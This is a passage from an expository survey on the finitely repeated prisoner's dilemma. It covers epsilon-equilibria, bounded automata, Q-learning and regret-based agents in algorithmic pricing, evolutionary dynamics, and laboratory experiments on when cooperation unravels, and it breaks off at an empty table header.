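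The model limits late-episode defection but does not eliminate it, since ordinary players never cooperate in round 10. Experimenters disagree about how well the model describes people. Andreoni and Miller judge it a good predictor in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, cite an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which the timing of defection did not fit the model.

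A learning agent could behave this way without holding any beliefs. If it trains against many partners and three in ten of them play grim trigger, its estimate of the value of cooperation will average over all of them. To use the reputation mechanism, it must also observe the partner's past moves and the round number. When two programs train only against each other, each faces a single rival whose policy it can eventually learn, and the uncertainty that supports cooperation may then disappear.

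### Players who ignore small gains

Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who defects in round 10 of the ten-round game gains only 2 points, or 0.2 points per round. In a 100-round game, the same gain from defecting in the last round would average 0.02 points per round. A player who ignores gains this small can keep cooperating.

The economist Roy Radner formalized this idea as an epsilon-equilibrium, in which each player's strategy earns within a small amount ε of the best payoff available against the others' strategies. His 1980 paper, reprinted as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009), models firms that choose how much to produce in each of a fixed number of periods. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, a cartel of any given duration is an epsilon-equilibrium. If there are many firms and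 the industry is short-lived, all epsilon-equilibria are close to competition.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation of any duration can be an approximate equilibrium because undercutting a shared threshold by one round always gains the same 2 points. A tolerance of 0.2 points per round, or 2 points over ten rounds, permits cooperation through all ten rounds and also cooperation that stops after round 3, so approximate equilibrium allows late-episode defection to disappear but does not predict that it will.

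A later result by Radner does support long cooperation. Friedman and Oprea explain that a player who defects too late loses little, whatever the partner does, but one who defects much too early can lose a lot. The table shows the most a player can lose from each choice, compared with the best reply, when the partner uses a threshold strategy.

| Player first defects in | Largest possible shortfall, in points |
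|---|---|
| round 1 | 18 |
| round 5 | 10 |
| round 8 | 4 |
| round 10 | 4 |
| no round | 4 |

In a game of 100 rounds, a player who waits until the last round to defect still gives up at most 4 points, but one who defects in round 1 could give up 198. A player who is unsure of the partner's threshold therefore has a good reason to wait.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on when the players measure the gain. Before play starts, two points are a small part of 52, but in round 10 the choice is between 7 points and 5. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, call Radner's original measure *ex ante* because it covers the whole game from the beginning, and propose measuring the gain when the player deviates. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players discount later payoffs, so a gain in a distant last round can look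 negligible at the start. Trigger strategies are then an *ex ante* epsilon-equilibrium. When the player makes the choice, the gain is no longer discounted, and constant defection is the only equilibrium unless the players would ignore a gain that large. Radner also considered an intermediate measure, the average gain over the remaining rounds.

In the ten-round example, the three measures lead to very different results for players who don't randomise:

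| How players measure the gain | Gain that they ignore | Longest cooperation possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten rounds, before play | up to 0.2 per round | all ten rounds |
| Average over the remaining rounds | up to 0.5 per round | rounds 1 to 7 |
| Average over the remaining rounds | up to 0.2 per round | round 1 only |
| Total points at the moment of choice | anything less than 2 points | none |

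Under the intermediate measure, players defect only in a fixed number of final rounds, however long the game is. For example, if players ignore gains of up to 0.5 points per remaining round, a gain of 2 points leads them to defect only when three or fewer rounds remain.

Mailath and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the stricter measure. A strategy that never falls more than ε short of optimal at the moment of choice would be exactly optimal in some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε/2. For cooperation to be optimal in round 10, the payoffs would have to be wrong by a whole point each, for example if cooperation and defection both really gave 6 points. Someone who relies on the *ex ante* measure therefore can't defend cooperation as the result of a slight error in the payoffs.

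Cooperation is easier to sustain in pricing games, because sellers can make small changes. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, shows that in smooth games a very small ε can support full cooperation until very near the end, and that play near the end hardly depends on how small ε is. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the threat of losing 0.25 units of profit after round 20 was enough to support the monopoly price for 18 of 20 rounds. Sellers who ignore gains of up to 0.25 units can sustain the same prices without that threat, even if they measure each gain at the moment of choice. If they ignore gains of only up to 0.025 units, the monopoly price still lasts for 17 rounds, followed by prices of roughly 1.84, 1.58 and 1.48.

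Learning agents fit these models because their precision is limited. An agent may stay at a strategy that is only nearly best if it stops adjusting once its improvements become small, or if its payoffs are too noisy to reveal a small difference. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the view that cooperation among learning algorithms may result from incomplete exploration rather than a stable equilibrium.

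Which measure applies depends on how the agent receives feedback. A program that chooses whole strategies by their episode scores has to distinguish a score of 52 from one of 50. A Q-learner that observes the round number keeps a separate entry for round 10, so it has to distinguish a payoff of 7 from one of 5, which is much easier.

### Players who cannot count to the last round

Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) keeps the assumptions of complete information and payoff-maximizing players, and limits only the complexity of their strategies.

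The measure of complexity comes from the finite automaton, a simple model of a computer with a fixed set of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Each state prescribes an action, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman defines the size of an automaton as its number of states. Grim trigger needs two states. It cooperates in the first until the other player defects, then moves to the second and defects forever.

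An automaton needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Its partner cooperates in the first nine rounds, so the automaton receives the same input each time, and only its state can distinguish one round from another. If it returned to an earlier state before round 10, it would repeat its earlier actions and either defect too soon or not at all.

If both players have at least two states but fewer than ten, it is an equilibrium for both to play grim trigger, and they cooperate in all ten rounds. Defecting only in round 10 would be profitable, but it requires ten states. A player with nine states could defect from round 9 onward, but this earns 50 points, the same as full cooperation. A player with fewer states would have to start defecting earlier, which earns less.

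However, the limit has to bind both players. If Row has ten states and Column has nine, Row will defect in round 10. Column has enough states to reply by defecting from round 9, and the players then reply to each other with earlier and earlier defections, back to round 1, because counting to an earlier round always takes fewer states.

Once both players' automata have ten states, no pair of fixed automata can sustain any cooperation, because each player could repeat its own moves up to the last round in which it cooperates and defect from that round on. Neyman's theorem still covers much larger automata, because players may choose among them at random. For any whole number k, in a long enough game of H rounds, if both players have between H^(1/k) and H^k states, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/k of those from full cooperation. For k = 3 and a million rounds,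 if that is long enough, the players could have from 100 to 10¹⁸ states.

The upper figure is surprising, since a player with so many states could easily count to a million. Roughly speaking, such equilibria work because the players choose a pattern of moves at random, and each must use the states that counting would require to store and follow it.

These results concern averages, so they don't show when the remaining defection happens. If the example runs for a million rounds, both players could defect in more than 160,000 of them and still average within a third of a point of the payoff from full cooperation. The theorem for large automata limits the share of rounds spent defecting, but unlike the nine-state example, it doesn't show that players cooperate in the last round.

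A later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, requires a tight limit on the size of only one player's automaton. If both automata have at least H states, and the size of one grows more slowly than exponentially with H, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach those of the infinitely repeated game. The ordinary equilibria return when the automata are exponentially large. In ten rounds, a partner's earlier moves can form 1,023 sequences, counting the empty one before round 1, so an automaton with 1,023 states can carry out any strategy, and if both players have that many states, they defect in every round.

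Other limits on strategies can have similar effects. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a very simple neural network that acts according to whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. With suitable limits on complexity, cooperation in almost all rounds is again an equilibrium outcome. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the success of cooperation in a simulation by Robert Axelrod to limits on strategies. Axelrod had allowed only certain strategies, and the restricted game had many equilibria with full cooperation and none in which both players always defected.

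The corresponding feature of a learning agent is its memory. But a pricing agent that doesn't observe the round number can still use prices to keep track of it. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, the agent can distinguish 225 situations, which is more than enough to count 20 rounds if the sellers change their prices a little each time. It loses track of how close the end is only if prices stay constant. If only one agent observes the round number, the example with ten and nine states suggests that the other agent's ignorance won't protect cooperation.

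### One rule for every round

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, limits players more strictly by not letting them treat any round differently from the others. Each player chooses a single lottery over modes of behavior and draws from it again at every decision. In a simple Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another such lottery.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Seven uses two modes. One follows grim trigger. The other does the opposite, defecting while cooperation is intact and cooperating once punishment has begun. A strategy is therefore just one number, the probability of following grim trigger in any round. Full cooperation, with both players following it all the time, is a simple Nash equilibrium exactly when

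(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R),

where H is the horizon. In the running example, R − P = 2 and T − R = 2, so the condition becomes 2(H − 1) ≥ 4. It holds for three or more rounds. With ten rounds, the left side is 18 and the right side 4.

The condition comes from adding up the effects of a small departure in each round. Suppose a player departs from grim trigger with probability 0.01 in every round. A departure in round t gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each of the 10 − t rounds of punishment that follow. The net gain is 2 in round 10, 0 in round 9, and −16 in round 1. The ten net gains sum to −70, so the player loses about 0.7 points on average. With only two rounds, the sum would be +2, and cooperation would fail.

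Dividing the condition by R − P gives H ≥ 1 + 2g, where g is the normalised gain from defecting on a cooperator. The condition doesn't depend on the loss from being exploited. The harder of the two games that Embrey and colleagues used has g = 2.5, so it would need at least six rounds.

In standard theory, players choose separately at every point of the game, so a player could follow grim trigger for nine rounds, defect in the tenth and earn 52 points. Simple Nash equilibrium rules out this plan by assuming that a player who makes defection more likely in round 10 also makes it more likely in round 1. Full cooperation remains unstable in the original game. The theorem establishes how long the game must be for cooperation to be the best uniform rule, and the minimum is only three rounds.

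The concept predicts no defection late in the episode, which counts against it as a description of people, who rarely cooperate after the eighth of ten rounds according to Friedman and Oprea. It better fits a learning agent that cannot observe the round number. If such an agent adjusts a single probability of defecting after mutual cooperation, the gain from defecting in round 10 and the losses from defecting in earlier rounds all affect that probability, and their combined effect favors cooperation. An agent that observes the round number can learn separately that defecting in round 10 gains two points. A neural network that takes the round number as an input lies between these cases, because what it learns in one round also changes its behavior in similar rounds, at least until further training teaches it to treat those rounds differently.

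Cooperation in the last round can also be an equilibrium without any limit on strategies if cooperating changes what the players want. Milchtaich and Weiss model players who start out selfish and, after each round of mutual cooperation, give more weight to the pair's average payoff. In the example, suppose the weight on a player's own payoff shrinks by 12% each time, falling from 1 to about 0.32 by round 10. Defecting on a cooperator then gives the player 7 points but the pair an average of only 4. The weighted value of these is slightly below the 5 points from mutual cooperation, so neither player wants to defect, even with no punishment to come.

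In general, cooperation in such a game can be hardest to sustain in the middle rounds, when the threat of punishment has weakened and the preference for cooperation is still developing. Milchtaich and Weiss find conditions under which only the first and last rounds need checking, and this example meets them. A pricing program, however, keeps the reward its designers gave it, usually its own profit, and a long spell of high prices won't add its rival's profit to that reward.

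## What theory says about learners: which ones unravel

Players can reach the backward induction outcome without reasoning about each other if they learn from their payoffs for long enough. *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2000) proves this for games in which players move one at a time. Each player values a move at the average payoff from all past plays that included it, and usually picks the move with the highest value but occasionally picks at random. Players don't need to know the others' payoffs, or even how many others there are. If the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium and random moves are rare enough, the players eventually follow that equilibrium except when they move at random. *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games* (Pak, 2006) proves a similar result for a wide range of rules for updating the values. Random moves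 can become rarer over time, but the players must never stop trying any move.

Neither theorem covers the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because its players move simultaneously. Q-learners that observe the round number can still unravel in much the same way.

### Solving and relearning

In a three-round version of the game with the usual payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, two Q-learners each observe the round number and whether anyone has defected yet. Neither discounts later points. Both start with a policy of cooperating until someone defects. After a defection, both defect and earn 3 points each in every remaining round. The table shows the values an agent would learn for cooperating and defecting before anyone has defected, depending on when its partner will first defect.

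| Partner first defects in | Round 1: cooperate / defect | Round 2: cooperate / defect | Round 3: cooperate / defect | Agent learns to defect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no round | 17 / 13 | 12 / 10 | 5 / 7 | round 3 |
| round 3 | 15 / 13 | 8 / 10 | 1 / 3 | round 2 |
| round 2 | 11 / 13 | 4 / 6 | – | round 1 |
| round 1 | 7 / 9 | – | – | round 1 |

The values in the first row settle from right to left. The agent learns from round 3 alone that defecting there earns 7 points. Only then can the value of cooperating in round 2 rise to 12, the 5 points from that round plus the 7 from round 3. The value of cooperating in round 1 then rises to 17. The agent thus solves the game backward against one particular partner, and learns to defect in round 3 but no earlier.

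Garrido-Merchán points out that subgame perfection is the same requirement as Bellman's principle of optimality, which the Q-learning update is based on. Both require an optimal plan to also be optimal from every later point onward. But a learning agent faces an ordinary decision problem, where Bellman's principle applies, only while the other agent's policy stays fixed.

Unravelling therefore also requires each agent to relearn after the other changes its behaviour. Once the first agent defects in round 3, the second earns 1 point there by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Cooperating in round 2 is now worth 8 points to the second agent and defecting is worth 10, so it moves its first defection to round 2. The first agent then learns to defect from round 1, and the second learns to do the same.

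Agents that keep relearning end up defecting throughout the episode, unless they stop after the first step of unraveling, in which case they defect only at the end. A ten-round game takes ten such steps to unravel fully, and each step happens only after at least one agent has learned that defecting a round earlier raises its payoff.

### Where relearning can stall

Friedrich and colleagues expect that imperfect learners can collude despite the backward induction argument if the episodes are long enough. The simplest reason is a lack of exploration. To learn that defection has become profitable in a round, an agent has to try it there. Suppose the second agent's estimate of the value of defecting in round 2 is 6, left over from when its partner defected in that round. The correct value is now 10, and cooperating is worth 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate passes 8 on the seventh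 try. If the agent makes 5% of its choices at random and half of these are defections, seven tries take about 280 episodes.

Programs often explore less as training goes on. Suppose the share of random choices starts at 100% and shrinks by a thousandth of its current value after each episode. After about 4,300 episodes, the agent can expect fewer than seven more random defections in any given round, so an entry that is still much too low will probably stay too low. Early exploration doesn't help much with the last rounds of a longer game. When both agents make half their choices at random, they get through the first eight rounds of a ten-round game without a random defection in only about one episode in 100, so they learn very little about what would happen in round 9 if both had cooperated until then.

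*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) contains an example of this from a game without a last round. The discount factor was 0.2, too low for punishment to deter defection. After mutual cooperation, defecting was in theory worth 6.25 and cooperating 5.25, so the agents should have learned to always defect. Instead, the simulated agents learned grim trigger, because they visited some of the relevant situations too rarely for their estimates to become accurate.

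An agent may also fail to detect the gain from defecting a round earlier, especially if it compares scores for whole episodes instead of keeping a separate value for each round. If each round's payoff varies randomly, say because demand fluctuates, the ten-round total has ten times the variance of a single round, so an agent that compares totals needs about ten times as many trials to detect the gain.

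The gain per round from defecting also shrinks as the horizon grows. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which the seller with the lowest price serves every customer. All sellers charge the highest price until someone undercuts it, and then they all charge zero. Over T rounds, no seller can raise its average profit by more than roughly 1/T of the highest price by deviating from this strategy.

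Learners can take a very long time to complete a long chain of steps, even when every step is possible. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (2021) considers games in which one action becomes unprofitable only after the players have dropped another, and learners see only noisy payoffs for the actions they take. A large family of standard algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to drop all such actions. A new algorithm, Exp3-DH, needs only polynomially many when all the agents use it. Unravelling in the prisoner's dilemma is the same kind of chain, but these general results don't establish how long it takes.

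Finally, an agent may use one value for several rounds. Jehiel and Samet (2007), in *Valuation equilibrium*, study players who group their moves into similarity classes and keep a single value for each class. While cooperation is intact, an agent that does not observe the round number could have one value for cooperating and another for defecting. Suppose each value is an average of episode scores, and the agent explores rarely but equally often in every round. Against a partner who first defects in round 10, cooperating has a value of 46 and defecting has only 42.6, because the average for defecting includes early defections that earned as little as 34. The agent therefore keeps cooperating, even though defecting from round 9 would earn it 50.

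By the same calculation, the agent keeps cooperating if its partner does not defect before round 7. A partner that observes the round number does best to defect only in round 10, so the two would cooperate for nine rounds and neither would have a reason to change. The nine-state automaton in Neyman's model could respond to a last-round defection by defecting earlier, but this agent cannot because it does not know which round it is in.

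### Training as a link between episodes

When two programs train only against each other, what one does in episode 500 affects how the other plays in episode 501, even if neither keeps a record of moves from earlier episodes.

Suppose one agent starts defecting in round 10 while its partner still cooperates. The partner's value for cooperating in that round is 5, and its value for defecting is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first defection lowers the value of cooperating to 4.6, and the seventh lowers it below 3. The partner then defects in round 10 too, and may go on to defect in round 9. If it does, and the first agent still waits until round 10 to defect, the first agent earns 44 points per episode, less than the 50 it earned when both cooperated throughout. The partner's learning therefore punishes the defection, but only in later episodes.

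But an ordinary Q-learner does not take this punishment into account, because its value for defecting in round 10 includes only that round's payoff. When the partner's behavior changes, the agent receives lower payoffs but does not link them to its own earlier defections. Even an agent that planned across episodes would know that training has a last episode.

The link between episodes can still sustain some cooperation, because two agents' estimates can rise and fall together. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), pairs of Q-learners play prisoner's dilemmas without memory of past moves, so they cannot retaliate. They settle on mutual defection only when the benefit of mutual cooperation is small. When it is large, they alternate between cooperation and defection in unpredictable cycles. With the payoffs used here, a return to cooperation could begin when mutual defection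 lowers each agent's estimate of the value of defecting toward 3. The estimate for cooperating stays near its old level because the agents rarely try it. If it becomes the higher estimate for both agents at about the same time, they switch back together and earn 5 each.

*Learned Collusion* (2023) finds that cooperation between such agents is fragile. Its simulated pairs go through long phases of defection, shorter spells of cooperation, and disorganized phases in which both agents assign high values to cooperation but fail to coordinate on it. More experimentation helps them escape mutual defection but makes cooperation harder to sustain.

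Q-learners face nearly the same problem in the last round of a fixed horizon. If they observe only the round number, each has just two Q-table entries for round 10 and no future payoffs to consider. They may therefore sometimes cooperate in round 10 even though defection always yields a higher payoff. A researcher could test whether joint learning sustains this cooperation by freezing one agent's policy and continuing to train the other. The second agent would then face a fixed decision problem, and with enough exploration it should learn to defect in the last round against any partner that still cooperates there.

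### Learners that drop dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah prove their result about competitive prices for any learner that is domination-avoiding. An action is empirically dominated at the 1% level if some other action would have earned more in at least 99% of past rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any share of rounds, however small, there is some level of domination such that the learner eventually plays actions dominated at that level in no more than that share of rounds, whatever its opponents do.

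When domination-avoiding learners play each other in any finite game, the share of rounds in which they use an action falls to zero if iterated strict dominance eliminates that action. This procedure removes every action that does worse than some other single action against everything the opponents might do, then repeats the comparison with the actions that remain. The learners follow the same sequence through experience, first abandoning actions that are always worse than some alternative. Actions that were useful only against the abandoned ones then do worse in nearly every round, so the learners abandon those too.

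In the market studied by Calvano and colleagues, this process eliminates every listed price more than two steps from the competitive price of 1.47. The 15 listed prices are about 0.039 apart, so sellers end up within about 0.08 of the competitive price.

Several common algorithms qualify:

- Fictitious play chooses the best reply to the past frequencies of the opponents' actions.
- Multiplicative weights chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight, which grows faster the more the action would have earned. It qualifies with a constant learning rate and a known horizon, and also with a suitably falling rate.
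- Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each action's past total and chooses the highest. EXP3 adapts multiplicative weights to learners that see only the payoff of the action they took.
- Learners with no swap regret would not have done appreciably better, in the long run, by replacing every use of one action with another.

A weaker guarantee, no external regret, requires only that the learner could not have done appreciably better by using one fixed action in every round. Nisan and Zerah show that learners with this guarantee can sustain arbitrarily high prices. For example, suppose two sellers have no production costs, no buyers leave when prices rise, and the competitive price is 2. Both sellers charge 100 in the same one of every 21 rounds and 5 in the other 20. Each earns about 4.76 per round. A seller that switched to a single fixed price would earn at most about 4.50, because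 a low price would miss the large profit in the rare rounds and a high one would sell almost nothing in the others. But in the rounds with a price of 5, a seller could increase its profit from 2.50 to about 2.93 by charging 3.90, and a learner with no swap regret would eventually make that change.

Q-learning is not domination-avoiding because it looks ahead, which can lead it to keep a high price that earns less today than a lower one. Nisan and Zerah compare this to delaying gratification, and regard it as the main reason their theorem might not apply to more capable agents. Remembering past prices does not by itself disqualify a learner, because a domination-avoiding learner can run a separate copy of its algorithm for each of finitely many situations and still be domination-avoiding.

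One learner with no external regret may not be enough to break up collusion if the other sellers keep their original strategies. In the model of Collina and colleagues, if one of N sellers has a profit at or below the median and switches to such a learner, the average price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N of the maximum. This limit is about 33% with ten sellers but about 85% with two.

### Applying the theorem to a fixed horizon

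The theorem's implications for a fixed horizon depend on what counts as an action. The derivation below starts from Nisan and Zerah's definitions, but its result does not appear in their paper.

Suppose first that the agent has a separate domination-avoiding learner for each round and history, and that each learner considers only the current payoff. Defection always earns 2 points more than cooperation, so every learner stops cooperating. This happens as readily in round 1 as in round 10, so cooperation does not unravel from the end and the length of the horizon makes no difference.

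Now suppose the agent chooses a plan for the whole episode and learns from its total score. The table compares two threshold strategies, one that starts defecting in round 10 and one that never defects first.

| Agent's plan | Partner first defects in round 1 | in round 9 | in round 10 | in no round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defect in round 10 | 28 | 44 | 48 | 52 |
| Never defect first | 28 | 44 | 46 | 50 |

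Waiting until round 10 to defect is never worse than not defecting first, but the two plans earn the same whenever the partner defects before round 10. Never defecting first is therefore only weakly dominated, and the theorem does not eliminate it. In fact it eliminates none of the threshold strategies. Against a constant defector, all of them earn 28 except constant defection, which earns 30. Against a partner who never defects first, constant defection earns the least. (The theorem does eliminate unconditional cooperation, because defecting in the last round always adds 2 points to it.)

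Domination-avoiding agents still cannot both settle on a shared threshold later than round 1. If both nearly always defect first in round 10, for example, each would have earned more in nearly every episode by defecting from round 9, so they have to abandon round 10. But the definition allows them to keep switching between plans. If the partner sometimes defects throughout and sometimes never defects first, neither of those plans is nearly always worse for the agent than another plan, so the agent can keep using both.

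Learners with no swap regret do have to unravel completely if they choose among threshold strategies. Their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which neither player can gain by replacing one plan with another whenever it would have used the first. If such an equilibrium included any cooperation, a player using the latest threshold could gain by switching. If the partner sometimes uses the same threshold, the player gains by defecting one round earlier. If the partner always defects sooner, the player gains by matching the latest of the partner's thresholds. Constant defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium. However, unravelling may take very long, because the exponential delays described in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* also affect algorithms with no swap regret.

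### Populations in which successful strategies spread

Evolutionary models replace the individual learner with a large population in which strategies that earn more than the average become more common. Cressman (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that mutual defection is stable in such a model when the number of rounds is known. From any initial mixture of strategies, the population converges to a Nash equilibrium strategy. The initial mixture determines which one, but in every Nash equilibrium the players defect in every round.

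Convergence to defection can take a long time. In Nachbar's simulations, defectors always eliminated cooperation in the end, but before that the population sometimes appeared to settle into partial cooperation for long periods.

The payoffs suggest one reason. Suppose that each strategy's numbers grow in proportion to its score, and that nearly all players start with strategies that never defect first. Players who defect only in round 10 earn 52 points against the majority's 50. If they start at one in a thousand players, they need about 170 generations to become as common as the majority. Constant defectors earn only 34 in such a population, so their share shrinks by about a third each generation. After 50 generations, it is less than a hundred-millionth of its original size. The strategies that would complete the unravelling must therefore recover from near extinction, and in a finite population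 they would have disappeared unless mutation kept reintroducing them.

### The centipede game and learning from a few trials

Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that the outcome can be quite different if players learn from only a few trials. Their *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (2019) studies a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. A player who continues loses 1 point and gives the other 3, and a player who stops ends the game. With four turns, the possible payoffs to the first and second player are:

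| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at turn 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player stops at turn 2 | −1 | 3 |
| First player stops at turn 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second player stops at turn 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 4 |

The second player gains by stopping at turn 4, so the first gains by stopping at turn 3, and so on back to turn 1. Much like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game has a fixed end, and each player is tempted to stop just before the other. But here the players move one at a time, so Jehiel and Samet's theorem applies, and players who average all their past payoffs and keep exploring learn to stop immediately.

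Sandholm and colleagues model two large populations, one for each role. From time to time, a player tries every strategy against randomly drawn opponents, a new one for each trial, and adopts the strategy with the highest total payoff. With one trial per strategy, populations in which everyone stops immediately stay that way, but even a few cooperators move them steadily away from that state. At any resting point other than this unstable one, more than 96% of matches finish at one of the last five possible endings, however long the game is. Exact calculations for games of up to six turns, and numerical ones for up to 20, gave just one such resting point, and it was stable.

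Cooperation spreads because players test each strategy against different opponents. A player may happen to test a cooperative strategy against a cooperative opponent and the others against opponents who stop early. The cooperative strategy then looks best, even if it would earn less on average. If the player adopts it, other players are more likely to meet a cooperator in their own tests. In the four-turn game, about 24% of second players end up planning to continue even at the last turn, where continuing only loses them a point.

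More trials weaken the effect only gradually. In the four-turn game with 32 trials per strategy, continuing at the last turn still gives a higher total than stopping there in about 28% of comparisons. With 200 trials, behavior cycles, and between 16% and 45% of first players continue at their first turn. When players know the exact distribution of opponents' strategies, the first player always stops immediately in the long run. *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation in the Centipede game* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán, 2022) found high cooperation even when players compare only two strategies at a time.

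Q-learners also rely on limited evidence. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate varies about as much as an average of 19 payoffs. But when two programs train only against each other, each always tests its actions on the same partner. Unless that partner explores or changes its policy between tests, one action can't look better because it met a more cooperative opponent. Sandholm and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to agents that train against a large and varied population.

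*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) applies the same learning process to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When players test each action once, everyone ends up defecting. A player adopts cooperation only if they meet a cooperator when testing cooperation and a defector when testing defection. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

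If players test each action k times, where k is at least 2, and g and ℓ are both below 1/(k − 1), the process leads to a stable state in which between 28% and 50% of players cooperate. Under this condition, cooperation looks better whenever a player happens to meet more cooperators while testing it than while testing defection. When the share of cooperators, p, is small, the chance of this is about kp, which is more than p, so cooperation spreads.

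The condition is hard to meet. The running example has g = ℓ = 1, which is exactly on the boundary for two tests, and a population of defectors is stable if players break ties at random. With three tests, everyone ends up defecting. In the market of Calvano and colleagues (g ≈ 0.25, ℓ ≈ 0.9), two tests would keep about 28% of sellers at the monopoly price instead of the competitive one, but three tests would not.

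Cooperation of this kind could survive in the last round of a fixed ten-round game, where punishment is impossible. But it would give agents a reason to cooperate in round 9 only if cooperation in round 10 were more likely after cooperation in round 9.

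## Experiments with people: does the first defection move earlier?

People who play the repeated prisoner's dilemma many times, with a new partner each time, also learn from their payoffs. Economists have run such experiments for decades, but two of the best-known early ones gave conflicting results on whether cooperation unravels.

Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had subjects play 25 games of ten rounds. The players settled into a pattern in which both cooperated until one defected, and then both defected to the end. About 18% of the first five games fitted this pattern, compared with about 96% of the last five. The average round in which players intended to make the first defection fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, which looks like unravelling. Andreoni and Miller found the opposite in 1993. Their 14 subjects played 20 games of ten rounds, and the average round of the first defection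 rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last.

These averages measure different things. Andreoni and Miller recorded when either player first defected. Selten and Stoecker wanted to know when each player would have defected, which nobody can observe if the partner defects sooner, so they relied partly on players' written comments and stated expectations. Embrey and colleagues point out that this second average covers a different set of players in each game, so it could fall even if no individual planned to defect earlier.

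### Learning to cooperate before learning to defect

To resolve the conflict, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, with 340 subjects in total. In every treatment with eight or ten rounds per game, the average first defection came later in the last game than in the first, but in every treatment with two or four rounds per game, it came earlier.

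They then ran their own experiment with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, all with the same payoffs and the same number of rounds, either four or eight. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5. The four treatments are called E4, E8, D4 and D8, after the version and the number of rounds.

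The results conflict because people have to learn to use threshold strategies. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. In the earlier experiments with eight or ten rounds, fewer than half of the players' sequences of choices fitted a threshold strategy in the first game. By the last game more than three quarters did, except in a study where people played only two games.

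This learning can hide unravelling. Suppose all players in a ten-round game intend to defect from round 9, but in half the pairs somebody defects in round 1 out of confusion. The average first defection is then in round 5. If the confusion later disappears and everyone defects from round 7, the average rises to 7, although the players now intend to defect two rounds earlier.

Similarly, in E8, cooperation in round 1 rose from 57% to 88% between the first game and the thirtieth, while cooperation in the last round fell from 26% to 9%. The average first defection was in round 5.3 in both halves of the experiment. But among pairs that cooperated in round 1, the first defection moved earlier, and the most common round for it became about one round earlier every ten games.

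The decline also spread backward from the end. Cooperation in round 8 fell almost from the start. In round 7 it rose briefly before falling, and in round 6 it rose for longer. Step-by-step relearning would produce this pattern. The overall cooperation rate in E8 was 48% in the first game, 61% in the eighth and 52% in the thirtieth, so if the experiment had stopped after eight games, experience would have appeared to make people more cooperative.

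In an earlier experiment, which Embrey and colleagues include in their reanalysis, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth found that players cooperated more in early rounds and less in late rounds as they gained experience. Both changes were weaker when the payoffs varied randomly around the same averages, as one would expect if people learn from their payoffs.

### Why longer games begin with more cooperation

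Embrey and colleagues propose that people cooperate more in longer games because cooperation is more valuable in them. Many researchers had instead assumed that people do so because they find it hard to reason backward through many rounds.

Their measure considers only two strategies, grim trigger and constant defection. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, grim trigger earns H against itself over H rounds and −ℓ against constant defection. Constant defection earns 1 + g against grim trigger and 0 against itself. If the partner plays grim trigger with probability p, the two strategies do equally well when

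pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), that is, when p = ℓ/((H − 1) + ℓ − g).

This value of p is called the size of the basin of attraction of constant defection. A player does better by always defecting if they think the probability that the other player uses grim trigger is below p, so a higher p means that cooperation requires more confidence in the other player. A longer horizon lowers p because each extra round adds a chance to gain from mutual cooperation, while a grim-trigger player who meets a constant defector still loses ℓ only once.

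In the ten-round game with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, the measure is 1/9. For the difficult game, the text of Embrey and colleagues gives g as 2.5, but the payoffs imply (87 − 39)/(51 − 39) − 1 = 3, which is also the value in their tables. The four treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | g | ℓ | Basin of constant defection | Round 1 cooperation, games 1–15 | Round 1 cooperation, games 16–30 |
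|---|---|---|---|---|---|
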